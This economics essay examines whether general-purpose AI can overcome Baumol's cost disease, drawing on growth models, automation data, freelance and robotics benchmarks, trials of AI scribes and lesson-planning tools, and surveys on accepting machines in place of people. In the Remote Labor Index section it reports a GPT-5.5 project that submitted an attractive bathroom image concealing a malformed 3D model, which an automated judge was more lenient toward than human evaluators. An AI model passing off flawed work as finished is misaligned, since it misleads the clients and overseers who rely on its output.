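| Stays below a ceiling | Falls to zero | Equal to the growth of compute |
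| Rises without limit, but more slowly than output (σ above 1) | Falls to zero | Equal to the growth of compute |
| Rises in step with output (σ of 1) | Stays constant | Growth of compute times the rest of spending's share |
| Rises faster than output (σ below 1) | Rises to 100% | Falls to zero |

Only the work in the first row meets Restrepo's definition of supplementary work, but growth is just as fast in the second. In the third row, if half of all spending went to the human service, 20% growth in compute would still give 10% growth in output. The Baumol constraint stops growth only in the last row.

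Some of the work on Restrepo's supplementary list may not belong in the first two rows. Thompson and colleagues point out that F combines production with consumers' tastes, so assuming constant returns also means assuming homothetic preferences. In practice, rising incomes shift spending toward healthcare, education and entertainment. Some goods also bring status because others cannot have them, and their prices could keep pace with incomes indefinitely. A seat at a famous violinist's concert might be an example.

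Laws and institutions also affect whether growth depends on a kind of human work. Judging can be supplementary if courts hear a roughly constant number of disputes. But if the law requires a human judge to approve every large contract, the amount of judging has to grow with the economy, and machines cannot legally do it.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar argument about checking AI systems' work. Its model treats human verification as the ultimate weak link, because machines that nobody checks can produce work that looks valuable but does damage. Even with 99% of the execution automated, the remaining human oversight would limit growth, so people "will indeed be missed". This would be a serious problem for Restrepo's argument if checking had to grow in proportion to output and only people could do it. The paper supports the first condition better than the second, because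 AI systems can also check one another. People would then still need some way to know that those checks were sound.

Bara (2025) notes in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* that controlling a dexterous robot may take far more compute than reasoning does. People remain necessary if even one physical bottleneck is impossible to automate, or if compute stops growing too soon. In Bara's numerical example, machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92.

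Those dates are unreliable. Bara estimates the world's AI capacity at 10²² operations per second but uses the same number for a full year, which understates annual capacity by a factor of about 30 million. Correcting this shortens the 92 years to about six. However, the example has only half a million workers, and raising that to 3.5 billion lengthens the wait to about 50 years. The possibility that some physical tasks stay human for a long time does not depend on any of these figures.

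Thompson and colleagues also question whether compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. The graphics chips that run most AI have kept improving for longer, and better algorithms can partly replace better chips, but both eventually reach limits. After that, compute could grow only if spending rose, and tasks that are expensive to automate might never be worth automating.

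Even if both premises are true, Restrepo's result describes a limit without giving a date for reaching it. The Baumol constraint applies until machines can do the last bottleneck task and the economy has enough compute to spare for it. That wait could be long even for tasks that machines can already do. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of computer vision that found human workers would remain cheaper for some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

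## Why general-purpose AI may reach sectors that earlier machines did not

Productivity may have grown slowly in teaching, care and other services because of the limits of earlier machines, rather than the nature of the work. Engineers had to design each machine for a narrow job, so a spot-welding robot can't mark an essay or calm a patient, and many service jobs never got a machine. A system that can learn most tasks might spread quite differently, in which case the past century would be a poor guide to the next few decades.

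Jones grants that AI is in some sense only the latest general-purpose technology, after electricity, semiconductors and the internet, but thinks that automating intelligence arguably has broader effects. Bayesian Investor goes further, arguing that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems built for a single task gave way to systems whose learning carries over from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, which Bayesian Investor considers too early to show the change. We can still learn from the historical record how much growth has depended on machines taking on new tasks.

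### What wider automation added to past growth

According to Jones and Tonetti, the moment of automation adds nothing to productivity. A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine and the worker cost the same, so at first it saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker mostly does not. Their accounting equation is

productivity growth = b + s × m

where b is the growth that would occur without any advantage from machines, s is the share of income that goes to capital, and m is how much faster machines improve than people do. For American private business since 1950, b is at most −0.1% a year, s averages 35%, and m is at least 3.6 percentage points. Together these give the observed growth of about 1.2% a year, nearly all of it from machines.

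The equation also shows why at least 87% of this growth would have disappeared if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. As machines improve, the tasks they already do become cheaper and make up a shrinking share of costs. Without newly automated tasks, capital's share of income (s) would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, whereas it actually rose to 42%. When s is close to zero, even very rapid improvement in machines adds almost nothing to the total.

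This result supports the reply to Baumol because past growth came mainly from extending machines to new tasks, which general-purpose AI is supposed to do well. It also supports the objection because the process was slow. Machines took more than 70 years to go from doing about a third of tasks to about four fifths. At that pace, automating half of the remaining tasks takes about 41 years, and the pace has slowed slightly since 2000, despite the spread of computers.

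Differences between industries are just as ambiguous. Between 1987 and 2017, machines took over about 4.2% of the remaining tasks each year in computer manufacturing and 2.4% in car making, but only 1.6% in retail. This pattern could have arisen because narrow machines work well in factories, or because serving customers is hard to automate in some lasting way.

To get these rates, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each task in a given year. They then averaged the answers. The lists include only tasks that people already did in 1950. The published prompt for the car industry includes an instruction to consider the fraction of farms that had automated a task, presumably left over from the agriculture version.

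The result depends heavily on the method. If automation went at half the rate ChatGPT reported, b could be as high as 1.1% a year and the advantage of machines as small as 0.1 points, so nearly all past growth could have come from something else. The result is less sensitive to σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Lowering σ from 0.3 to 0.1 cuts the lost growth from 87% to 57%. Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the "weak link" in the results of their January 2026 draft, which found that freezing automation would have eliminated essentially all productivity growth.

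The 87% figure also depends on the assumption that machines would have improved just as fast if nobody could have automated anything new. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that researchers would presumably have changed what they worked on.

### Why slow tasks attract investment

The Baumol constraint makes slow tasks more rewarding to automate. Suppose a task accounts for 5% of an economy's costs and σ is 0.3. A machine that halves the task's cost lowers total costs by about 3%. Now suppose everything else becomes 100 times cheaper relative to this task. The ratio of spending on the task to spending on everything else rises by a factor of 100^(1−σ), or about 25, so the task now accounts for 57% of total costs. The same machine would then lower total costs by about 30%.

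Because of these incentives, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* objects that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out research aimed at bottleneck tasks. The model may also leave out generality. Jones and Tonetti use data since 1950 to estimate how steeply machines' abilities fall from the easiest tasks to the hardest. In their fast scenario, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, but their abilities still fall just as steeply across tasks, so the machines do not become more general.

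A general-purpose system would narrow the differences in how hard tasks are to automate. If it could learn bookkeeping, it might need only a little more effort to learn to handle insurance claims, whereas an older machine would have needed a new design. The essay suggests adding "digital workers" to the model as a separate input that grows with investment. These workers would relieve the shortage of human labour if they were useful in the tasks where today's machines are weakest. If they were only better at what software already does, the bottlenecks would remain.

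A company that builds a machine for one small task has to recover the whole development cost from customers who need that task done. The developer of a general model can spread that cost over thousands of tasks, so even a small market might justify the extra training needed to serve it.

Incentives alone can't explain why AI might reach sectors that earlier machines did not, because people have had good reason to automate teachers' work since at least the 1960s. AI would also have to make research on automating such work more likely to succeed.

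### When automation spreads faster than costs shift

The model in *Data-Driven Automation* shows how a learning system could keep reaching new tasks without anyone aiming it at them. The productivity of machines at task i is

fᵢ × Dᵢ^η

where Dᵢ is the amount of data about the task, fᵢ measures how useful those data are, and η is a number between 0 and 1. A low η means that extra data soon bring little benefit. If η is 0.2, doubling the data raises productivity by about 15%. Data accumulate whenever anyone performs the task, so workers gradually train the machines that may replace them.

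If tasks are complements, automation can't stop permanently. If it did, machines would still improve at the tasks they already do, those tasks would become cheap, and the cost of using machines would fall toward zero relative to wages. People would go on doing the next task in line and producing data about it, so the machine that could do that task would keep getting better. Eventually the machine would cost less than the worker, and automation would resume. The shift in costs that Baumol described therefore helps automation, because it makes human work expensive compared with machines.

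The general condition for full automation in the long run is σ ≤ 1/η. Because η is below 1, the limit is always above 1, so the result covers weak substitutes as well as complements. With η at 0.2, the condition holds for σ up to 5. Above the limit, if tasks differ enough in how useful their data are, machines may concentrate in the tasks with the most data, which then produce still more data, while people keep the others. This incomplete automation would matter less for growth, since the economy could easily substitute other things for whatever people still made.

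These results assume that data about one task are useless for every other task. If data can help with other tasks, and some chain of such benefits links every task to every other, full automation follows at any σ. For example, a model might learn from legal work how to handle insurance claims, and from insurance claims how to run a benefits office.

How far learning transfers between tasks is an open question. *Data-Driven Automation* cites research in which AI models trained on one task improved at similar tasks but had mixed results on different kinds of tasks. It also quotes DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, who saw some evidence that better coding improves general reasoning but wanted to see much more. If transfer is weak, the paper's model predicts rapid automation in a core of data-rich industries and a long delay elsewhere.

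The last tasks take especially long to automate. When the stock of machines is fixed, the share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is time. If η is 0.2, the exponent is −1/4, so elapsed time must grow 16-fold for the human share to halve. In one simulation, automation proceeds steadily until machines do about 95% of tasks, then slows markedly. If people also invest in more machines, the model produces explosive growth within a finite time, even when tasks are strong complements.

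The model's main weakness is its assumption that enough data can make machines arbitrarily productive at any task. This rules out what worries sceptics most, an essential task at which machines improve for a while and then stop improving. Data also accumulates less automatically than the model suggests. A self-driving car records its surroundings as it drives, but a night nurse's work produces little data beyond a few notes. *Data-Driven Automation* calls this a "cold start" problem and predicts that hired experts, video and workplace monitoring will solve it. AI companies already pay lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce training data.

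Private incentives push automation toward bottlenecks, but too slowly. When tasks are complements, the best policy in the model puts more machinery into data-poor tasks than companies choose to, because companies ignore how their own production adds to the data available to everyone.

### How general AI is at computer work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a good test of generality. It measures the percentage of real freelance projects on which human evaluators judge an AI agent's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the index covers 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. The projects include architecture, 3D modelling, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps.

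The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, more than 16 times the best score a year earlier. Anthropic also says the two new models, which are the same system with different safeguards, designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in black-hole physics, and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Earlier machines, such as combine harvesters and welding robots, had a much narrower range.

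Part of the increase up to mid-2026 came from a better setup. The testers gave each agent a computer with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. Even so, the budget for Fable 5 was only $150 per project, a quarter of the average price of the human work.

AI agents do about as well on projects that took a professional a long time as on short ones. Their ability varies by type of work. As of mid-2026, they could finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes but couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time video game. This unevenness matters when tasks are complements, because one step the AI can't do may hold up a whole project.

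Clients also need to know which results are good, so if three in five projects still fall short, someone has to check every project. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and found that it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had passed only 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model was malformed. Spotting this meant opening the 3D file in the right software and looking at it, which is the kind of work that is difficult for agents too.

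The index covers work that begins with a written brief and ends with a file. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A model can practise maths and programming with constant feedback, because a computer can check a proof or run a program's tests millions of times, but a teacher may not find out for years whether a lesson did any good. In *Data-Driven Automation*, tasks with such sparse feedback have a low fᵢ, which delays automation but doesn't prevent it. Much of the work in sectors with slow productivity growth is probably of this kind.

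Coding still involves many people, even though it has abundant data and automatic tests. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). That figure counts every change in which a person had some part, so it is compatible with large savings in programmers' time. A change that once took a programmer a day and now takes ten minutes of direction would still be in the 88%.

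Demand for workers may also shift toward work that involves AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. This result is consistent with people moving to tasks AI can't yet finish, but it doesn't show how much human work AI has replaced elsewhere.

### Robots and physical work

Physical work is a harder test of generality. Jones and Tonetti cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people tend to be hard for machines, and vice versa. Evolution refined human walking, vision and dexterity over millions of years but did not prepare us for chess or difficult mathematics. If the paradox holds, we can infer little about nursing or plumbing from progress on the Remote Labor Index.

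Bayesian Investor disagrees, arguing that software is no longer the main obstacle to replacing human labour with robots. The post argues that robots can now learn about as well as people do and mostly need more data and computing power, and that the remaining problems are fairly ordinary hardware engineering. It cites two research projects on robot dexterity and predicts that the rapid gains on cognitive benchmarks will carry over to physical tasks.

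Home cleaning is a useful test because every home is different and most are cluttered. In July 2026, ABC News reported in *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) that a start-up was charging selected customers $30 an hour. Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, described the service as a bet that humanoid robots can succeed in homes, where automation had struggled.

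Tau Robotics usually sends two cleaning robots to each home. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reports that, as of December, people at a central location were operating all of them with help from AI. The robots' bodies can evidently do enough of the work for the company to charge for it, but the robots can't yet do it alone, which counts against the claim that software is no longer the main obstacle. However, each cleaning session could provide recordings of a person guiding a robot through an unfamiliar home, which are the data a learning system would need.

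Kitchens and warehouses are more predictable places to start. In *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids*, Popa (2026) described a robot that packs orders and loads boxes. It runs on AI from another company, Physical Intelligence, so the robot maker didn't have to develop all the software itself. Anthropic reports that its newest models have made substantial progress on robotics evaluations. The experts in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* expected wider adoption in homes to take years.

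Forecasters disagree most about care, teaching and building work. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep some of this work for at least several decades, while Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever parts of it growth requires. An early sign of which forecast is right will be how many robots one operator can supervise. If every home-cleaning robot needs its own operator, the cost of cleaning a home still rises with wages, as Baumol's theory predicts, but if one operator can supervise 20 robots, wages would be a small part of that cost.

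## Automating the tasks around a human service

AI could make a medical visit or a school lesson much cheaper even if a person still conducts it. Doctors also write notes, order tests and fill in insurance forms, while clerks book appointments and send bills. Teachers plan lessons and mark homework. If AI takes over this surrounding work, the service partly escapes the Baumol constraint. The effect is larger when less of the cost comes from the time spent with the patient or class.

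### A large saving that happens once

Suppose a visit to the doctor costs 100, of which 30 pays for time face to face with the patient and 70 pays for everything else. If AI cuts the cost of everything else by nine tenths, to 7, the visit costs 37. Face-to-face time now accounts for 81% of the cost. A second cut of nine tenths would lower the price only from 37 to 30.7, and even free support work would leave it at 30. The saving also varies a good deal with the starting split:

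| Face-to-face share of the original cost | Price after the first cut | Face-to-face share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 53% |
| 30% | 37 | 81% |
| 50% | 55 | 91% |
| 80% | 82 | 98% |

After the cut, the price rises with wages again. If wages rise 2% a year relative to the price of manufactured goods, and the support work still costs 7, the visit returns to its old price of 100 after about 57 years. If AI made the rest of the economy grow fast enough to raise wages 10% a year, this would take 12 years.

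Visits would still become more affordable for patients, because wages have roughly tripled by the time the price returns to 100. Paying for a visit then takes about a third as many hours of work as it did at the start. Baumol (2006) argues more generally in *The Arts in the “New Economy”* that if productivity rises in every activity, even unevenly, a society can afford more of all of them. He attributes the belief that it must cut back on the arts, health care or education to "a sort of money illusion".

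The effect on total growth is more limited. A fall in cost from 100 to 37 over ten years amounts to productivity growth of about 10% a year. If services like this one account for 30% of all spending, they would add about 3 percentage points a year to real GDP growth. That would roughly double the recent growth rate of the world economy, but growth would still be far below the 30% a year that counts as explosive. After the ten years, the contribution would fall to almost nothing.

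Automating paperwork could also let doctors see more patients. Paul Lukac, the chief AI officer at UCLA Health, says in 24x7's *Evidence grows AI scribe accuracy concerns remain* that doctors often spend two hours on paperwork for every hour of patient care. At that ratio, a nine-hour day includes three hours of care. Cutting the paperwork for each hour of care by nine tenths would leave 12 minutes, so the same day could include seven and a half hours of care. This would help most where a shortage of trained doctors keeps patients waiting.

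However, more visits and cheaper visits are largely the same gain. A doctor who sees more patients for the same salary costs less per visit, so adding the two effects would count the freed hours twice. The calculation also depends on doctors accepting two and a half times as much conversation per day, which might tire them more than the paperwork did.

### Why the slow part takes over the budget

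Baumol, Blackman and Wolff (1985), in *Unbalanced Growth Revisited*, gave the classic objection to this kind of escape and called it "asymptotic stagnancy". Some activities combine a part that improves quickly with a part that hardly improves. At first the fast part makes up most of the cost, so the whole activity gets cheaper. But as the fast part gets cheaper, its share of the cost shrinks. A passage quoted in Asymptosis' *Asymptotically Stagnant Activities* describes it as "innovating itself out of its cost-dominating position". Its further progress then matters less, and eventually the activity's costs behave like those of the slow part alone.

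Their example, computing, was surprising because no industry seemed to be improving faster. Hardware prices collapsed in the 1970s, but programming and maintenance still took a great deal of skilled labour. Baumol's *Information Technology and the Service Sector* cites the 1985 paper for estimates that this work rose from perhaps 20% of computing budgets at the start of the 1970s to some 80% at the end.

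A hypothetical example reproduces that shift. Suppose a computer department uses fixed amounts of hardware and labour, and each year hardware gets 20% cheaper while labour gets 5% more expensive. If the department's budget starts at 100, with 80% spent on hardware, it falls to about 41 after ten years, with 79% spent on labour. The total falls by 15% in the first year. By the tenth year it has almost stopped falling, even though hardware is still getting 20% cheaper each year, and after that it rises.

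In *Electronics, the cost disease, and the operation of libraries*, Baumol and Blackman (1983) reported no sign of the growing cost advantage that people had expected computerised libraries to have over conventional ones. The advantage did not appear because software and other labour took up more of the budget as hardware prices fell.

Baumol's favourite example was the violinist, who must travel as well as play. A New York violinist can now reach an engagement in San Francisco in a small fraction of the time it took before the Second World War. Baumol still doubted that productivity in live violin playing had even doubled in 300 years, whereas the number of watches a worker could make in a year had risen more than a hundredfold. Computers had likewise helped theatres and humanities teachers only with peripheral tasks such as word processing and record keeping.

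Baumol also feared that the process could slow growth elsewhere. Better information technology raises productivity across the economy, which makes the remaining labour in computing and research more expensive. Businesses then use less computing and research than they otherwise would, so productivity grows more slowly.

Computing has turned out to be a poor example of permanent stagnation. A program takes a lot of labour to write, but another copy costs almost nothing to supply, as Baumol observed in his 2006 chapter. If ten times as many people use it, the labour per user falls by nine tenths even if programmers never get faster. AI has also begun to do much of the programming itself. Baumol had been careful about such forecasts, admitting in the earlier chapter that long data series had exposed some embarrassing published mistakes, because a trend could last thirty years and then suddenly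 stop.

The objection is much harder to answer when the labour has to be repeated for every customer. A recorded lecture can reach a million students for little more than it costs to reach a thousand, but a teacher who answers each student's questions needs a thousand times as many hours. Baumol argued in 2006 that labour-intensive work generally comes to dominate even the budgets of the mass media. A larger audience can still share the cost of a television programme, whereas each patient needs a separate visit.

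### What happened to the time saved in trials

In recent trials on two of these support tasks, writing medical notes and planning lessons, AI produced smaller savings than the nine tenths in the example above.

An AI scribe records a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note, which the doctor then corrects. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-month randomised trial that began in November 2024. The trial assigned 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time on each note than those working as usual, while DAX Copilot made no significant difference.

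24x7 reports that the average time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. It also fell by 18 seconds in the comparison group, so the tool itself saved about 23 seconds per note. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would therefore save less than eight minutes, which is too short to fit in most additional appointments.

A second randomised trial, at UW Health in Wisconsin, gave an AI scribe to 66 doctors and other practitioners in three waves of 22 (UW Health, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*). According to the medical news site Consultant360, the scribe reduced exhaustion and time spent on notes but did not significantly increase professional fulfilment. A larger study without random assignment compared more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians at the same institutions.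 One of the study's researchers says the time savings were too modest to fully explain the changes in burnout (Mass General Brigham, *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*).

The result for teachers was larger in percentage terms. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-week trial with 259 science teachers at 68 English secondary schools. The trial randomly gave 129 of them, at 34 of the schools, access to ChatGPT and a guide to using it (Education Endowment Foundation, *Could using ChatGPT and guide cut teachers’ planning time*). The others agreed to plan without generative AI. NFER, the research foundation that ran the evaluation, reported that teachers with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13, 31% less than the 81.5 minutes the others spent. The evaluation found no loss of quality,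 according to *EEF: ChatGPT cuts lesson planning by nearly a third* (Tes, 2024).

The 25 minutes saved is less than 1% of a 50-hour working week. The figure covers only one subject for two year groups, so teachers with other classes might save more. The trial also used GPT-3.5, the free version of ChatGPT in summer 2024, which was far weaker than current models. The teaching and scribe trials are better evidence about the first tools than about what AI could do now.

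None of these results shows that the saved time led to more service or lower prices. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* says that longer studies at several institutions still need to measure effects on the quality and cost of care. The clearest benefit so far is that workers are less exhausted. This is to be expected at first, because a school timetable fixes the number of lessons, and a teacher who finishes planning early doesn't get an extra class. Someone has to change the timetable, or add appointments to a clinic's schedule, before the saved time can increase output. Until then, GDP statistics would show the same number of lessons at the same cost, even if teachers got home half an hour earlier.

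The savings may also be small because each tool took over a single task. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of necessary steps and finds that the gain from AI depends on whether the steps it can do are next to one another. Suppose a clinic follows each visit with eight steps that take a person five minutes each, and AI can do four of them. If those four come in a row, a person checks the AI's work once, at the end. If they alternate with human steps, a person has to check it four times. At two minutes a check, the clinic saves 18 minutes per visit in the first case and 12 in the second.

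It can even make sense to give AI a step that people do better, if this avoids interrupting a sequence of steps done by AI. Demirer and colleagues find that existing uses of AI fit the model, since AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. An AI scribe that only drafts notes might save little, while a system that also ordered the tests, chose the billing codes and booked the next appointment could save much more than separate tools for those tasks would save in total.

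### How far the remaining human work can improve

So far, the face-to-face part of the visit has stayed the same while everything around it became cheaper. But a doctor with less paperwork might also give better care. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study this possibility in *O-Ring Automation*, using a model in which the qualities of all the tasks in a job multiply together, so one task done badly lowers the value of the rest. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Imas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs* that nobody wants a drummer who is mostly on the beat, or a cook who follows most of the recipe.

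In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one of them, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. Automating one task therefore changes how much a firm gains from automating the next, and a firm may do best to automate several at once, even if the machines improve only gradually. Common measures of a job's exposure to AI leave this out because they add up the risk to each task separately. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such measures overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks depend on one another.

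How much the human part improves depends on the value of extra time. Suppose a doctor spends 20 minutes with each patient and 40 on the paperwork. If AI takes over all the paperwork, the doctor can give each patient a full hour. If quality rose in proportion to time, the visit would be three times as good. If each doubling of time made it only 15% better, which seems closer to most people's experience of long appointments, the visit would be about 25% better. In both cases the improvement happens once, because the doctor has no more paperwork to give up. A clinic that uses the freed time for longer visits also can't use it to see more patients.

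Better support work can also raise the value of the visit, because the quality of the whole service is the product of the quality of each task. If a service consists of ten tasks and people do each of them 95% as well as possible, the result is only about 60% as good as it could be. Machines that did nine of the tasks perfectly would raise this to 95%, a gain of nearly 60%. After that, only the tenth task could be improved. Many support tasks, such as billing, can't be improved further once they are done correctly.

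The benefits of some support work have no obvious ceiling. An AI that studied a pupil's homework could tell the teacher exactly which step in long division the pupil had misunderstood, and half an hour of teaching might then achieve what used to take two hours. As the AI improved, the same half hour could achieve more and more. In the multiplying model, steady improvement would keep raising the value of the service even if the teacher never changed, much as growth continues in Baumol's model when the elasticity of substitution is 1. This requires people to care more about what the pupil learns than about the time a teacher spends with the pupil. Detecting the effect would also require much longer trials, because they would have to measure learning or health as well as time. The evidence so far is mostly personal accounts. In UChicago Medicine's *Studies suggest ambient AI saves time, reduces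 burnout and fosters patient connection*, for instance, a physician says that colleagues with AI scribes have more energy for small improvements, such as ordering laboratory tests further ahead of a visit.

If the human part becomes more valuable, it may also become more expensive. Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation can raise workers' income because it increases the value of the remaining tasks. In the earlier example, a 50% rise in pay for face-to-face time would raise the price of the visit from 37 to 52. Autor and Thompson argue in *Expertise* that the effect on pay depends on which tasks disappear. If the remaining work requires more expertise, fewer people qualify to do it and wages rise. If it requires less, more people can enter the occupation and wages fall, which would make the service cheaper.

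In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a remark by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and has more time to understand what a client wants. If that last tenth of the work had taken a tenth of lawyers' time, the same number of lawyers could handle ten times as many cases, provided clients had that many. To handle more than that, lawyers would have to spend less time on each client, or clients would have to accept advice from a machine.

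## Whether people accept AI and robots in place of human service

If most clients will accept legal advice from a machine, the price of that advice will follow the price of computing, even if lawyers work no faster than before. Better machines won't lower the price if clients insist on a person. Coey (2025) notes that technology by definition can't perfectly replace something people want only from other people. How far AI can relieve the Baumol constraint therefore depends partly on why people want human service.

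### Three reasons for wanting a person

The simplest reason to prefer a human is that the person does the job better. For example, a good nurse notices when a patient has gone pale, which a chatbot can't do if it can't see the patient. AI can remove this reason by improving, and it may not have to fully catch up, since many people will accept a slightly worse service at a tenth of the price.

People also prefer human service because they trust workers who have something to lose by being careless, such as a surgeon's licence or a babysitter's reputation. A good record can partly make up for this difference in trust. Passengers in several American cities already pay for driverless taxis, for example. A company can also accept liability for its machine's mistakes, or one doctor can answer for the advice a machine gives to hundreds of patients, which would keep a human in charge with very little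 labour per patient unless the law required more.

The last reason is that buyers are sometimes paying partly for the person. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell calls such goods "human-intrinsic". A concert is one example, because putting it on partly means employing human performers. Similarly, computers play chess better than any human, but the best human players still earn money because spectators want to watch people compete. Better AI can't remove this reason, although tastes may change.

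Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate objections to automation that fade as technology improves from objections of principle. They collected 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations, according to Market Design's *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* reports that the 2,357 Americans who took part accepted automation of about 30% of occupations today and 58% if AI were better and cheaper than a person. It also reports that 94% to 96% of them accepted AI as an aid to human workers.

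If AI became better and cheaper, people would therefore come to accept it in 28% of occupations but still object in 42%. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), Riley's research suggests that resistance comes from doubts that automation is feasible rather than from ethical objections. Such doubts could also explain some of the 42%, because a person who can't imagine a machine being a better nurse may reject one for practical reasons even when the survey asks them to assume it is better. The figure therefore probably overestimates how much work people want only from humans. It also counts occupations equally, however many people work in them.

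Some opposition is clearly moral, though. Research quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that most American opponents of AI would not change their minds even if it proved safe and beneficial. It also found, from 69,890 news headlines, that moral language about AI was at least as common as moral language about vaccines and genetically modified food. Those two precedents differ, since most people get vaccinated despite the opposition, but European farmers grow very few genetically modified crops.

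### Whether enough capability makes up for the missing human

Restrepo argues that a sufficiently capable machine can overcome a preference for people. He doubts that anyone would still insist on a human therapist if an AI performed as well as the world's best, knew the patient perfectly, never got tired and was available at any hour. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". In his model, therefore, a task that involves human contact costs more to automate but can still be automated.

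The example of the sick child is persuasive because parents care far more about the child's recovery than about who brings it about. It is much weaker evidence about services in which the result is hard to separate from the person providing it, such as company for someone who is dying. Parents could also accept the machine's diagnosis and still want a nurse to hold the child's hand. The nurse's time would then remain expensive even as medical skill became cheap.

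In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu accept that some of these preferences may last but argue that they cover too little of the economy to prevent explosive growth. They guess that people would value 5% to 10% of today's tasks only if a human did them, and they take 0.7 as a realistic elasticity of substitution (σ) between the things people consume. If machines supply everything else in unlimited amounts and displaced workers move to the human-only tasks, the earlier formula applies and output rises by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)), where f is the human-only share. The table shows this increase for several shares, including the 42% from the survey, and how long it would take at 30% growth a year.

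| Human-only share of tasks | Output multiplies by (σ = 0.7) | Years of 30% growth | Output multiplies by (σ = 1/3) | Years of 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22,000 | 38 | 89 | 17 |
| 10% | 2,200 | 29 | 32 | 13 |
| 25% | 100 | 18 | 8 | 8 |
| 42% | 18 | 11 | 3.7 | 5 |

Even the bottom row allows several years of explosive growth if the change happens quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore think it "very unlikely" that a preference for human work would prevent such growth. They add that AI systems might one day own property and buy things for themselves, and might not particularly prefer human service. Energy use, chip production and military strength could also grow explosively even if human tastes held back GDP.

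Their estimate of 5% to 10% is a judgement without survey evidence, and raising it from 10% to 42% reduces the gain more than 100-fold when σ is 0.7. The formula also assumes that people's tastes stay the same as they become richer. If rich people care more about human service than poor people do, people would spend a growing share of their money on the human-only part of the economy as they became richer, and growth would slow sooner than in the table.

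### Why human work might become more valuable

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that AI will move spending and jobs into what he calls the relational sector. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he defined this sector as goods and services whose value depends partly on human involvement. His examples include teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and handmade goods. Part of his argument is that people want some things more when others can't have them. Such desires are hard to satisfy because they depend on comparison with other people rather than on a fixed need.

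Imas tested this with Kristof Madarasz by telling some participants that a random group of people would be unable to get a product. This roughly doubled what participants were willing to pay for the same product. Participants were anonymous, so they couldn't have been trying to impress anyone. In a later experiment with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Making a print the only copy raised its value by 44% if a human had made the artwork, but by only 21% if AI had generated it. Imas attributes the difference to people seeing anything made with AI as easy to reproduce, even when there is only one copy.

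These results are better evidence about art and luxury goods than about care, because exclusivity may add to a collector's enjoyment of a print but is rarely why patients want a nurse. The AI-generated prints also gained value from being unique, so exclusivity doesn't always require human work.

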